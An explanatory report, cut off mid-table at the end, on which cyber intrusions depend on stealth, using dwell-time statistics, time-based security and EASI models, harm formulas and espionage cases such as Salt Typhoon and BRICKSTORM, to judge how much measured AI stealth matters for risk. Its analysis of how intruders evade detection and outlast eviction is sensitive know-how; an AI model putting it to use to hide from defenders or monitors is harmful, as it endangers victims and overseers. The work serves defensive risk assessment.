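# Which cyber attacks depend on stealth, and how much stealth measurements should count in judging AI risk

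## What it means for an intrusion to be stealthy

A cyber intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system or network. The intruder may be a criminal who wants money, an intelligence service that wants documents, or software acting with little human direction. Intrusions can lead to theft, extortion, the shutdown of services and damage to machinery. An intrusion is stealthy if the defender does not notice it for as long as the attack requires, which may be minutes or years.

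How long an intruder needs to stay hidden depends on what the intruder wants, so security specialists assess the need for stealth separately for each threat model. A threat model describes the attacker, the target, the route, the purpose and the harm. For example, a criminal group might enter a hospital's network with a stolen password and lock its records for ransom, while a foreign intelligence service might use the same password to follow a minister's treatment. The first day of the two intrusions might look identical in the hospital's logs. But the criminals need to stay hidden only until they have locked the records, whereas the spies need to stay hidden for as long as they want information, because they lose their source if somebody closes the account.

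### From log entry to eviction

Suppose a firm selling medical equipment keeps its customer records in a database. On Monday an intruder signs in to the firm's remote-access service with an employee's stolen password. On Tuesday and Wednesday the intruder explores the network and finds a route to the database server, and on Thursday copies the records to a computer elsewhere. The copying is the harmful act, and the three days between sign-in and copying are the time to objective.

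The firm has several chances to notice the intrusion. The remote-access service logs the account, time and network address of Monday's sign-in, though the entry may not look odd by itself. The exploring is easier to notice, because software that monitors individual machines for suspicious behaviour (endpoint detection and response, or EDR) may raise an alert when an employee's account starts probing servers it has never touched before. On Thursday the network equipment records a large outgoing transfer. An analyst who reads the midweek alert, finds the sign-in from an unfamiliar address and phones the employee can close the account before the intruder reaches the database. If no one does that, the firm may learn of the intrusion from a customer who has received a fraudulent invoice, from the police, or from the intruder, who demands money.

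People use "getting caught" to refer to several different stages. Recording is writing a trace of the intrusion to a log. Alerting is automatically flagging a trace as suspicious. Detection is when a defender recognises malicious activity. Response is what the defender does next, usually starting with containment, which stops the intrusion from spreading. Eviction is removing the intruder's access, which may happen long after detection or may fail.

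Many traces of an intrusion go undetected, mostly because of the volume of events. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence on a computing system, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or a system, or that breaks the law or security policy. Large organisations generate far more suspicious-looking events than people can read, so they filter them with software, which they have to tune to keep both false alarms and misses at a tolerable level. Someone must then judge whether what remains meets the organisation's criteria for an incident. The guidance notes that signs of an intrusion may be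 more obvious late in the attack, when its impact may also be much larger.

The stages can be far apart, as they were in a 2024 intrusion at a large US federal agency. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the chronology in September 2025. The intruders got in on 11 July 2024 by exploiting a flaw, made public eleven days earlier, in a public-facing mapping server. On 15 July the agency's EDR software flagged one of their tools on that server, but nobody at the agency saw the alert. On 24 July they used the same flaw to enter a second server. They also reached a database server and a web server that had no endpoint protection. The agency's analysts did not start investigating until 31 July, when new alerts came from the database server.

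The web logs recorded the intruders' scanning before the break-in, as CISA's investigators later found. The first alert came four days after the break-in, and detection took twenty days. The intruders were not especially quiet. They relied on publicly available tools, guessed passwords by brute force and scanned the network extensively in the second half of July. They stayed hidden largely because nobody was reviewing the alerts continuously. A tester watching the same intruders attack a well-staffed network might have called them noisy.

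The agency still had problems after it detected the intrusion. It contained the intrusion by 1 August, but its response plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. It could not give CISA remote access to its log-analysis system, and CISA had to wait for a change-control board before installing its own monitoring software. Such delays matter because a defender who has found one compromised machine does not yet know about the rest. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on other machines without the organisation's knowledge. Defenders also sometimes delay containment on purpose to watch the intruder and gather evidence, which risks letting the intruder get further. Against a very sophisticated intruder, they may have to replace hardware.

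### Four things the word can mean

People who call an intrusion stealthy may have any of four things in mind.

People who call an intrusion stealthy may mean that the intruder stayed unnoticed until reaching the objective. For example, a victim might first learn of the break-in from a ransom note. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review of the intrusions that this security firm investigates, victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 14% of the 2025 cases. The attacker chooses when this kind of stealth ends. Being noticed after that can be part of the plan, since a victim has to know about the attack before paying a ransom.

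Calling an intrusion stealthy may mean that the intruder stayed unnoticed for as long as the access lasted. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, comes close to this. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) reports that the worm escaped detection for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Because it damaged them gradually, an operator who understood the trouble early could have cut the harm short. The harm therefore depended on continued concealment, unlike the harm from a ransom attack.

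A stronger claim is that nobody ever discovers the intrusion. No record can include such a case, so the nearest evidence is intrusions that investigators found but could not fully reconstruct. In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with the Chinese government, got into email accounts that Microsoft hosts for American officials and others. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from one of the victims, the State Department, according to Lawfare. The intruders had access to some accounts for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*, and the official US review criticised Microsoft for still being unable to explain exactly how they had done it. The group had forged its way in with a stolen signing key, a secret that the email service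 accepts as proof of identity. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the review's finding that Microsoft does not know when the group discovered what the key could do.

Gaps like this can arise without any special skill on the intruder's part. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so, as Mandiant points out, they cannot tell how a year-old intrusion began. In the federal agency's case, CISA also never learned how the intruders raised their privileges on the machines they entered, and it could not recover most of the files on one of the servers.

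Finally, people may call an attack stealthy when the defender noticed it but could not tell who was behind it. Identifying the attacker is called attribution, and it is separate from detecting the attack. In May 2025, a Nevada state employee mistakenly downloaded malicious software. The state discovered the resulting ransomware attack in August, took nearly a month to fully restore its services and spent at least $1.5 million on recovery. When it published its account of the attack that November, nobody had yet identified the attacker, according to Audacy's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*.

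An intrusion can be stealthy in one of these ways and not in another. Nevada's attacker stayed hidden for about three months, then revealed its presence by deploying ransomware, but remained anonymous. Investigators have named Storm-0558 and identified a presumed sponsor, but they still cannot explain part of its method. Anonymity protects an attacker from arrest or retaliation, and may well make the attacker bolder next time, but it does not preserve access once the defender has found the intruder. The definition given at the outset, avoiding notice for as long as the attack needs, therefore fits both the ransom crew and Stuxnet. It does not require permanent secrecy, and it applies whether or not the attacker is identified.

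### Dwell time

Dwell time, the time from first compromise to detection, is the usual measure of how long real intruders go unnoticed. For the federal agency it was 20 days. Mandiant puts the global median for its 2025 investigations at 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. In 52% of the cases the organisation first detected the activity itself, up from 43%. An outside party notified it in 34%, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. These figures cover only intrusions that someone eventually found and investigated.

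That restriction is severe for a measure of stealth, because the best-hidden intrusions are left out of the sample. The median is also an unreliable measure of intruders' skill at hiding because a ransom note can end the count. In those cases, a short dwell time shows that the attacker worked fast, not that the defender was good at detection. The share of intrusions detected internally has a similar weakness, since an organisation may find an intruder itself but only after the data has been stolen.

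The rise from 11 days to 14 is also hard to interpret. In *M-Trends 2026*, the announcement of the figures, Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, says the rise probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, particularly at evading defences. The longer report puts more weight on the mix of cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, double their share the year before, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Espionage groups typically stayed for 122 days, far longer than the overall median, so a larger share of them would raise the median even if none had become better at hiding. The change in mix seems the safer explanation, though both could be true.

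### Stealth as a probability

Axelrod and Iliev give stealth a number, and their model shows where its value to an attacker comes from. They imagine someone who holds a means of exploiting a weakness in a target's system, which they call a resource, and who must decide when to use it. Two probabilities describe the resource over one period, say a year:

S (stealth) = Pr(the resource survives, if the attacker uses it now)

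P (persistence) = Pr(the resource survives, if the attacker does not use it now)

Both depend on the target's vigilance as well as on the resource itself, so the same tool is less stealthy against a well-protected network than against a carelessly defended one.

The stakes, s, vary from one period to the next, and the attacker acts only when they reach some threshold T. Write G(T) for the average gain from acting and w for the discount on gains a period later. The value of the resource, V, is then

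V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Stealth appears only in the term wSV, the discounted value of being able to use the resource again. In the worked example, the stakes are the roll of a die, w is 0.9 and P is 0.8. If stealth is 0.1, the best policy is to wait for a roll of 3 or more, and the resource is worth 4.29. If stealth is 0.8, the best policy is to use the resource every time, and it is worth 12.50, nearly three times as much. For an attacker with no interest in a second use, w is zero and the value falls to Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T), which does not depend on S.

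The model leaves out the important possibility that a defender notices an attack partway through and stops it, because the attacker always gets the full G(T) when the resource is used. It also deals with whether a tool survives, which is not quite the same as whether an intruder goes unnoticed on one network. An attacker who will strike only once still depends on stealth if he needs four undisturbed days, like the thief at the medical-equipment firm, but hardly does if he needs four minutes, unless the defender can act within minutes.

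Most of this experience concerns human intruders. AI tools helped some of them, but Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches came directly from AI. Evaluators now test AI agents on intrusions, and some of these tests measure how soon, how often or how clearly the intruder was noticed. The results always depend partly on the defender in the test, as the federal agency's unread alert shows. Even a perfectly reliable stealth measurement would not be enough to judge risk, because a thief, a spy and an extortionist lose different amounts by being noticed. Judging risk also requires knowing for which attacks an AI system's stealth changes the expected harm.

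## When detection comes early enough to limit harm

Detection can stop only the part of an attack that is still unfinished, and only if the defender acts before the attacker completes it. So its value depends on how long the attack takes, how soon the defender notices it, and how long the defender then needs to respond.

### Time-based security

Winn Schwartau, a writer on information warfare, turned this comparison into a formula and published it for practitioners in *Time-based security explained* (1998). A network is secure, on his account, if

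P > D + R

where P is the protection time (how long the defences hold up an attacker), D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react to it. In an article for Times Higher Education he recalls working this out on bar napkins in Warsaw with a companion, while their hosts were five hours late. They wanted a way to measure security, and they settled on time as the unit.

Schwartau illustrates the formula with a jewellery shop. A hammer breaks the plate-glass window immediately, so P is zero. The alarm registers the break within a second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive. D + R, which he calls the exposure time, is then 121 seconds, and the shop's risk is whatever thieves can take in that time. For a computer network, he imagines a detection system that needs ten seconds and a reaction that takes nine minutes: two to notify somebody, five for that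 person to get to where they can act, and two to fix the problem. He adds that notification alone can take up to 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

Schwartau also sets P to zero for networks, because nobody can measure how long their protections will hold. This seems too pessimistic for many intrusions. The thief at the medical-equipment firm got in immediately with a stolen password but still needed four days, including the day of the copying, to find and take the customer records. If P includes all the work between entry and harm, it equals the attacker's time to objective, which is rarely zero.

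He also calls reaction the most critical part of the scheme, and a neglected one. Suppose an organisation takes a day to detect an intruder and a week to evict him, for an exposure time of eight days. Better monitoring might cut detection to an hour, but that would reduce the exposure time by only 12%, to seven days and one hour, and a thief who needs four days would still succeed. If the organisation instead cut its reaction to one day, the exposure time would be two days and the thief would fail. An AI agent that took twice as long to detect would extend the original exposure time from eight days to nine.

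*When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes a hijacking that was detected early but met no response in the air. On 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was taking it to Geneva. The plane landed at 6:02 without a Swiss air force escort, because the air force did not operate before eight in the morning on weekdays.

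### Looking for real durations

Farhang and Grossklags tried to find out how long the three stages last in practice. They searched the VERIS Community Database, which contains 5,856 publicly disclosed breaches. Of these, 1,795 involved hacking or malicious software, but only 150 of those had an exact discovery time, with a mean of 198 days.

The 58 usable entries for containment time had a mean of 10.5 days. The database defines containment time as running from the first compromise, yet many entries gave a containment time shorter than the discovery time, which the definition rules out. Farhang and Grossklags think the people filling in the reports entered the time they had spent on recovery, which would make the figure closer to a reaction time. If so, detection took about nineteen times as long as reaction on average, and faster detection could have helped these victims much more than it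 would help an organisation with a week-long response. The federal agency described earlier showed a similar pattern, with twenty days to detection and about one more to containment. But six victims in the database noticed the attack within seconds and still reported containment times between 90 minutes and two months.

Protection time is the hardest to find. Only five entries give the exact time the thieves took to get data out: two days in two cases, and a week, two weeks and two months in the others. In the four with a discovery time precise enough to compare, the data was gone before anyone noticed. Farhang and Grossklags treat this as a very preliminary indication and consider the timing data as a whole insufficient for robust conclusions. The sample is also skewed, because a database of breaches will contain few thefts that a defender stopped in time.

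With so little data, they turned to theory. Their model is a game in which an attacker and a defender compete to control one resource. The attacker strikes every t_A days and the defender checks every t_D days. An attack takes p days to succeed, a check takes d days to reveal it, and a reset takes r days. If the defender checks often enough (formally, if t_D ≤ t_A − p − d − r), then after each attack the attacker controls the resource for an average of

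t_D/2 + d + r

days. Protection time has dropped out. Take a defender who checks every 14 days, needs one day to detect and seven to react, and faces an attack that takes four days to succeed and recurs every 60 days. The attacker holds the resource for 15 of every 60 days. Instant detection would save one of those days, and a one-day reaction would save six.

If the defender checks rarely (t_D ≥ t_A + p + d + r), the defender's share of control is (t_A + 2p)/(2t_D). Here the share doesn't depend on detection or reaction times, so detecting attacks faster doesn't help. A rational defender may still check rarely if checking is expensive. In the paper's numerical example, a check costs ten times as much as an attack, and the two sides settle on a check every 28.9 units of time and an attack every 14.9. With those values, the formula gives the defender control about 36% of the time.

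The model makes the strong assumptions that the defender cannot detect an attack in progress and that every check on a compromised system eventually succeeds. It also scores each side by its share of time in control. This measure suits an intruder who profits from each day of control, but not a thief who needs the resource only once.

### Timely detection in physical security

Physical security had a similar principle, called timely detection, two decades before Schwartau. Sandia Laboratories developed a method for estimating whether guards could stop a thief or saboteur at a nuclear site. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes this method, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. It calculates the probability of interruption, which Sandia's *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the probability that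 the response force arrives before the adversary has finished.

For a single sensor, EASI multiplies the probabilities that the sensor detects the intruder, that the alarm reaches the guards, and that the guards then arrive in time. It estimates the last probability by comparing the time the intruder still needs with the guards' response time, allowing for random variation in both. With several sensors, it weights each sensor's result by the probability that no earlier alarm got through.

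Bennett and Sasser (1978) give an example in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* of a saboteur who climbs a fence, crosses open ground, breaks through two locked doors and reaches a vital component. The guards need four minutes on average to respond, and an alarm has a 90% chance of reaching them. The last column below is calculated with their formula.

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Minutes of work left | Chance guards arrive in time after an alarm |
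|---|---|---|---|
| Camera over the open ground | 30% | 7.6 | almost 100% |
| Outer door | 97% | 3.6 | 13% |
| Inner door | 97% | 0.1 | about 0% |

The probability of interruption is 35%, although the same figures give a probability of about 99% that at least one alarm reaches the guards. The site would look very well protected if we asked only whether the guards noticed the saboteur. Most of the 35% comes from the mediocre camera, because the two excellent door sensors trigger too late to contribute much.

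Bennett and Sasser then vary the inputs. Improving the camera's detection probability from 30% to 80% raises the probability of interruption to 75%. Cutting the response time from four minutes to two, with the original camera, raises that probability to 91%, because the alarm on the outer door now comes early enough for responders to interrupt the attack.

Timely detection and time-based security are nearly the same rule. P > D + R is equivalent to P − D > R, which compares the time the intruder still needs when detected with the time the defender needs to respond. The second form makes it easier to see that a barrier in front of the first sensor does not help the defender, because it increases P and D equally. In its slides, Sandia (2024) puts this as "There is no delay without detection" and counts an alarm as detection only once an operator has assessed it. By that standard, the federal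 agency's unread alert of 15 July does not count as detection.

*Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to attacks that combine computer intrusion with physical entry. The researchers, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, simulated many attacks on a critical electrical substation in which the intruder tried to open a switch by hand or by computer. For any route, they could identify the last point at which a response would still arrive in time. They also separated sabotage from theft, because a saboteur succeeds when the switch opens, whereas someone stealing an object still has to get it out of the building. A data thief has an easier escape, which is complete once the copy reaches a computer he controls.

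The method's weakness is its inputs. Laboratories have timed people breaking through doors and fences, but MacDonald and colleagues found little comparable data for computer defences and used notional values. Even for physical barriers, Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, also at Sandia, criticise the traditional practice of adding up task times with little regard for uncertainty. EASI does allow for variation in how long each task takes, but it assumes the times vary independently.

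### Three patterns of harm

Time-based security gives only a yes or no answer, and EASI needs a floor plan. Judging how much a change in stealth matters requires a model that gives a graded answer without a floor plan. The formulas below are an original illustration, not a published model.

Suppose the defender detects and evicts intruders at a constant rate λ. If λ is 0.01 per day, an intruder who is still inside has about a 1% chance of losing access on any given day, however long he has been there. The mean time to eviction is 1/λ, or 100 days, and the chance of still having access after t days is exp(−λt). λ covers both D and R because it counts only intruders who are evicted, not those who are merely detected.

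Some attacks do all their harm in one act, such as copying a database. If the act causes harm L and the intruder needs τ days to reach it, the expected harm is

L·exp(−λτ)

When λ rises by one per cent, expected harm falls by λτ per cent. This sensitivity to detection equals the time the attack needs divided by the mean time to eviction.

Other attacks do harm for as long as the intruder has access, as when a spy reads a minister's email. If each day costs the victim v and the intruder wants H days, adding up v·exp(−λt) over those days gives

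v(1 − exp(−λH))/λ

The sensitivity is 1 − λH/(exp(λH) − 1). It is about λH/2 for a short campaign and approaches 1 for a long one. It never exceeds 1 because the harm done before eviction has already happened, so a defender who halves the spy's stay can at most halve the harm.

*Assessing the risk of advanced persistent threats* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) models a similar pattern. It represents an organisation as a network of machines. Each machine loses value at a steady rate while an attacker controls it, and returns to safety at a rate that depends on how much the defender spends on response. The expected loss is the total over all machines and days. For a single compromised machine that the attacker never regains, the equations reduce to the formula above. Yang and colleagues also prove that risk in the full model rises with the duration of the attack and falls as the response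 improves.

Finally, an intruder may gain access now in order to cause harm later, for example by shutting down a power grid in a future war. If the date is τ days away, the expected harm is again L·exp(−λτ) and the sensitivity is again λτ. What changes is the size of τ, which may be months or years. If nobody knows the date in advance and the occasion arises at a random rate q per day, averaging over all possible dates gives

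L·q/(q + λ)

with a sensitivity of λ/(q + λ). This cannot exceed 1. The occasion sometimes arises early, while the intruder still has access, and those early cases put a limit on how much the defender gains from faster eviction.

### A worked example

Suppose the mean time to eviction doubles from 100 days to 200, perhaps because attackers have become much harder to notice. The two middle columns show expected harm as a percentage of the harm the attacker would do if never evicted.

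| Attack | Mean of 100 days | Mean of 200 days | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft that takes one day | 99.0% | 99.5% | up 0.5% |
| A year of spying | 26.7% | 46.0% | up 72% |
| Disruption on day 365 | 2.6% | 16.1% | 6.2 times |
| Disruption at a random time, after 365 days on average | 21.5% | 35.4% | up 65% |

The thief hardly benefits, since he was almost certain to succeed anyway. The spy gains about 70 days' worth of secrets. The saboteur who has to wait exactly a year gains the most in proportion, because his access has to last the whole year. If his opportunity comes at a random time instead, his gain is much closer to the spy's, so the claim that stealth is critical for delayed sabotage depends quite heavily on assumptions about timing.

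Suppose the mean time to eviction on a well-monitored target doubles from 12 hours to 24. The one-day theft then succeeds 36.8% of the time instead of 13.5%, so the expected harm is 2.7 times as large. The same theft gained only 0.5% on the badly monitored target. Its sensitivity to detection is 2 here, compared with 0.01 on the badly monitored target, and is more than double the 0.90 for a year of spying on that target. To judge how much an attack depends on stealth, one has to know how long it takes and how quickly the defender evicts intruders, as well as whether it is theft or espionage.

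Proportional gains can mislead when the starting chance of success is close to zero. The medical-equipment thief, who needs four days, would have a 0.03% chance of success if the defender's mean time to eviction were 12 hours, and a 1.8% chance if it were 24 hours. That is an increase of about 55 times, but he would still nearly always fail. In absolute terms, doubling the mean time to eviction helps a one-off attack most when the attack takes about 1.4 times the original mean, because its chance of success then rises from 25% to 50%. A much quicker attack succeeds without the extra time, and a much slower one fails even with it. To find out whether an AI system's stealth matters, it therefore makes sense to test first the attacks that take roughly as long as the defender's mean time to eviction.

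### What detection after the act can recover

The formulas treat harm as final once it has happened, which is often too pessimistic. A defender who detects an intruder late can still reset passwords, cancel access keys, rebuild machines, restore files from backups and investigate how the intruder got in. But the defender cannot take back documents the intruder has copied. Replacing damaged machinery, where possible, takes time and money, and an injury caused by a failed machine may be permanent.

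RSA Conference published a comparison that uses the theft of 110 million card numbers and other data from the retailer Target. If Target had stopped the intruder before the download, it would still have had to check and perhaps reinstall its systems, but it would have avoided more than $150 million in brand damage, legal settlements and other costs. This counterfactual estimate may be rough, but the distinction between cleanup costs and losses from the theft is sound. Cleanup costs about the same whether detection comes just before the theft or just after it, but only detection before the theft prevents those losses. Farhang and Grossklags found 17 entries that gave both a discovery time and some figure for losses, and nine of those listed legal or regulatory costs, which reinstalling systems does not reduce.

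Some stolen information loses its value when the defender acts. A card number is worthless once the bank cancels it, and a forged login fails once the service stops accepting the stolen key used to forge it. The theft happens all at once, but most of the harm builds up steadily until somebody revokes the secret, so detecting the intrusion a day after the theft can be nearly as good as detecting it before. A patient's diagnosis or an engine design cannot be revoked, so the harm is complete when the copy leaves the network.

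If an attacker has access to a system but plans to disrupt it later, the defender can still prevent all of the disruption by completely evicting the attacker first. Doing so a day before the planned date prevents as much disruption as doing so a year before. The defender still has to pay for the search and the rebuilding, and may never be sure that no access remains.

### Where a constant rate fails

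Targets differ in how quickly they discover breaches, so a single λ does not describe them all. If the breaches in the VERIS database had been discovered at a constant rate with a mean of 198 days, victims would have discovered about 10% of them within 20 days and 26% within 60. They actually discovered 23% and 33%. There are more early discoveries than a constant rate predicts, and a long tail of late ones raises the mean, as one would expect from a mixture of attentive and inattentive victims.

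Differences in how quickly targets evict intruders matter a good deal for short attacks. Suppose half of all targets evict intruders after 10 days on average and the other half after 390. The overall mean is 200 days, and a constant eviction rate with that mean would give a ten-day attack a 95% chance of success. The true figure for a randomly chosen target is 67%. An attacker who can recognise the slower half will do much better than 67%, and a risk assessor who cares about the faster half should not use the average at all.

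Defenders also learn. When a security firm identifies a new malicious program, it can make the program detectable at all its customers at once, so λ jumps instead of staying constant. But this learning is uneven. Farhang and Grossklags cite a 2009 analysis in which the security firm Damballa scanned over 200,000 samples of malicious software with a leading antivirus product over six months. The product missed almost half on the day they arrived, and 15% remained undetected after 180 days. If it had kept finding half of the remaining samples every day, virtually none would have been left after three weeks. The analysis is old and covers files rather than intruders, but it resembles the breach data in that many cases were found quickly and the rest went undetected for much longer.

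Attackers can also influence the rate. Hermans, Hamers and colleagues (2018) model an adversary who schedules a project's activities to stay undiscovered for as long as possible, using nuclear weapons development as their example. In their game, the adversary's best choice is to start each activity late. This keeps the risk of discovery low for much of the project and concentrates it towards the end, when less time remains for a response.

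The constant rate also merges detection and eviction into one event, although an attacker may change his behaviour between the two. In MacDonald and colleagues' simulation, the intruder avoids notice until the defender detects him, then switches to the fastest option available. Like a slow response, this switch means that the defender has to detect him earlier. Suppose the medical-equipment thief needs four days at his quiet pace and the firm needs one day to evict him. If he keeps that pace, the firm has to detect him by the end of the third day. If he can work twice as fast once he knows he has been detected, he can fit two days of quiet work into the day that eviction takes, so the firm has to detect him by the end of the second day.

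## Espionage

The steady-harm formula assigns the same harm to every day of a spy's access, whether or not the victim knows about him, so it leaves out part of what a spy gains from stealth. Stealth helps a spy who reads a minister's mailbox avoid eviction and keep reading new messages. It also makes the messages more useful, because a minister who believes they are private keeps writing what he thinks and carrying out the plans he describes.

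### The value of a victim's ignorance

A victim may learn of a theft long before stopping it. Suppose the minister's staff discover the spy in March but cannot remove him until May. In March the minister can move sensitive discussions elsewhere, change a negotiating position, replace codes and transfer an official whose secret work the messages mention. The spy can still read the mailbox until May, but it no longer contains much worth reading. The staff could also leave him there and write messages to mislead him. If his government later discovered this, it would have to doubt everything it had collected since March, and probably some earlier material too, because it would not know when the deception began.

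When Chinese hackers turned up in American phone networks, the chief information officer of the US Department of Homeland Security told staff to use only department-issued devices for official work, to prefer Microsoft Teams, and to be cautious about phone calls and text messages, according to Biometric Update's *Salt Typhoon hacks expose US telecom; government steps up response*. The investigation was still going on, but staff who followed the advice gave the hackers less to intercept, even on networks that had not yet been cleared of them.

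The same hackers may have targeted the systems through which phone companies give investigators court-approved access to calls and messages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). An earlier version of that report, quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird, described the hackers as apparently engaged in counterintelligence, which means protecting one's own spies and catching other people's. A list of tapped numbers could show China which of its agents the Americans had identified. China could warn those agents at once, and would still benefit even if the Americans discovered the theft the next day. It could also have the agents give false information on the tapped lines, but that would work only while the Americans trusted the wiretaps.

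### How long spies stay hidden

Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 122 days in 2025 for espionage and North Korean IT workers. These workers take remote jobs under false identities, and they lose both the salary and the access when an employer finds out.

Some spies stay undetected much longer. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a system at will. Google attributes its use to UNC5221, a hacking group aligned with China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Use 'BRICKSTORM' Backdoor to Breach US Firms*. Google's investigators have responded to these intrusions since March 2025 and found that the intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average (The Hacker News, 2025). A few very long intrusions can raise this mean, so it is not directly comparable with the median of 122 days.

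As a rough comparison, suppose defenders detect spies at a constant rate and evict them immediately. A median of 122 days then corresponds to a mean of 176 days, and a spy who wants a year of access gets 154 days on average. With BRICKSTORM's mean of 393 days, the spy gets 238 days on average.

Much of this concealment comes from putting the backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that host virtual machines, which often cannot run EDR software. Kutscher adds that such devices have little storage, so investigators find few traces on them. An intruder who would set off alarms on an office laptop within an hour might go undetected for a year on one of these machines. BRICKSTORM's dwell times therefore partly reflect what the victims monitored, and they don't show how long the same intruders would stay hidden on a fully monitored network.

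The long stay also limits what a victim can learn after detection. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days and finds the intruder on day 393 has no record of the first ten months. Mandiant warns that such victims may have to assume, and disclose, the worst case. A victim of espionage also doesn't know which plans and people the spy has read about, so it has to change either too much or too little, and the spy keeps some of his advantage after he loses access.

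Attempts to remove the intruders may also fail. Kutscher says their foothold on these appliances routinely survives standard clean-up. In September 2025, Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. If they do, the average of 393 days leaves out intruders who were still hidden when Google calculated it.

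### Salt Typhoon

The hackers who broke into the American phone networks belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, and American officials say that China's government backs it. According to the FBI, the campaign began in 2019 and was discovered in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). It had hundreds of victims over those five years, and the hackers may have spent much less time inside any one of them.

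The Chinese hackers got into American telecom networks through flaws in Cisco routers and in equipment made by Fortinet, a security firm, according to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*. In August 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives suggested another possible entry point. American carriers had standing connections to data centres that may have housed equipment belonging to three Chinese state-owned carriers. Regulators had barred the Chinese carriers from connecting directly to American networks but had never made them remove their equipment from the data centres. The committee found only that these connections may have helped the hackers.

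Routers are useful to spies because other people's communications pass through them. The FBI says that the hackers intercepted more than a million call records and could track Americans' locations. They also targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 people, including Donald Trump. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* reports that Anne Neuberger, a White House official, said they had recorded calls of very senior political figures. A call record shows who phoned whom and when, so a spy who steals a year of them in one night learns a good deal about a person's contacts. To hear future calls, however, the spy must still have access when they take place.

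The public learned of the campaign from press reports in early October 2024. In its account, the Congressional Research Service does not say who discovered the campaign, and it lists the discovery among the matters Congress might examine. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated the Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft, might have established who did, but the Trump administration cut the board, as the New Lines Institute notes.

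By December 2024 the White House had confirmed that the hackers had infiltrated at least nine American communications companies, according to the National Law Review. T-Mobile fared much better than most. Its security staff noticed someone exploring the network from a router at its edge and removed the intruders before they reached customer data, according to unnamed sources in Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that, as the final step, the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the cable of a compromised system. This was in November, when the press had been reporting the campaign for weeks, so T-Mobile's staff knew there was something to look for.

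Eviction took longer elsewhere. After the hack became public, CISA said the hackers were still inside the carriers and that it was "impossible" to predict when they would be fully evicted, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Bloomberg's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) reports that AT&T declared its network clear on 28 December 2024. This is the company's own assessment, and the BRICKSTORM cases show why it is hard to tell whether network equipment is clear.

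The group has remained active. ITPro reports that Salt Typhoon is the suspect in an intrusion, discovered in December 2025, into email systems used by congressional staff, including aides to the House committee on China. The intrusion's start date is not public, so it may have begun before the October 2024 exposure.

### Which thefts survive discovery

Salt Typhoon kept spying after it was exposed, but this does not show that spies hardly need stealth, because a group can survive exposure and still lose much of its access. T-Mobile's intruders lost their way in, and if AT&T is right, so did AT&T's. The campaign continued because the group had many victims and defenders needed months to evict it from some of them. Slow eviction helps noisy intruders as much as quiet ones. The group also faced little punishment, although the US government sanctioned one person and one company in January 2025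 for alleged roles in the hacks.

Some stolen material keeps its value after the victim finds out, which is a better reason to doubt that espionage always needs lasting stealth. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, describes thefts of this kind by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian state espionage. The group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the whole mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the product's architecture, parts list and suppliers. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

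The drone company could not have taken its design back even if it had discovered the theft a day later. People cannot easily change their names or dates of birth either, but a government that learns identity records have been stolen can at least warn or move the people most at risk.

Stolen source code can lose more of its value once the theft is discovered. According to Assured (2025), the BRICKSTORM intruders look for the source code of widely used business software, and Google's researchers believe the intruders analyse the code they steal. If they are looking for flaws to use against the software's customers, the code is most useful while its maker is unaware of the theft. Once the maker knows, it can search the code too, but this helps only if it finds and fixes the flaws first and its customers install the fixes.

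One campaign can have several of these aims. Larsen's *BRICKSTORM* describes a campaign whose likely aims were geopolitical espionage, access to further targets and theft of intellectual property. The table below is this report's own classification by aim.

| Aim | How long the spy must stay hidden | What he loses on discovery |
|---|---|---|
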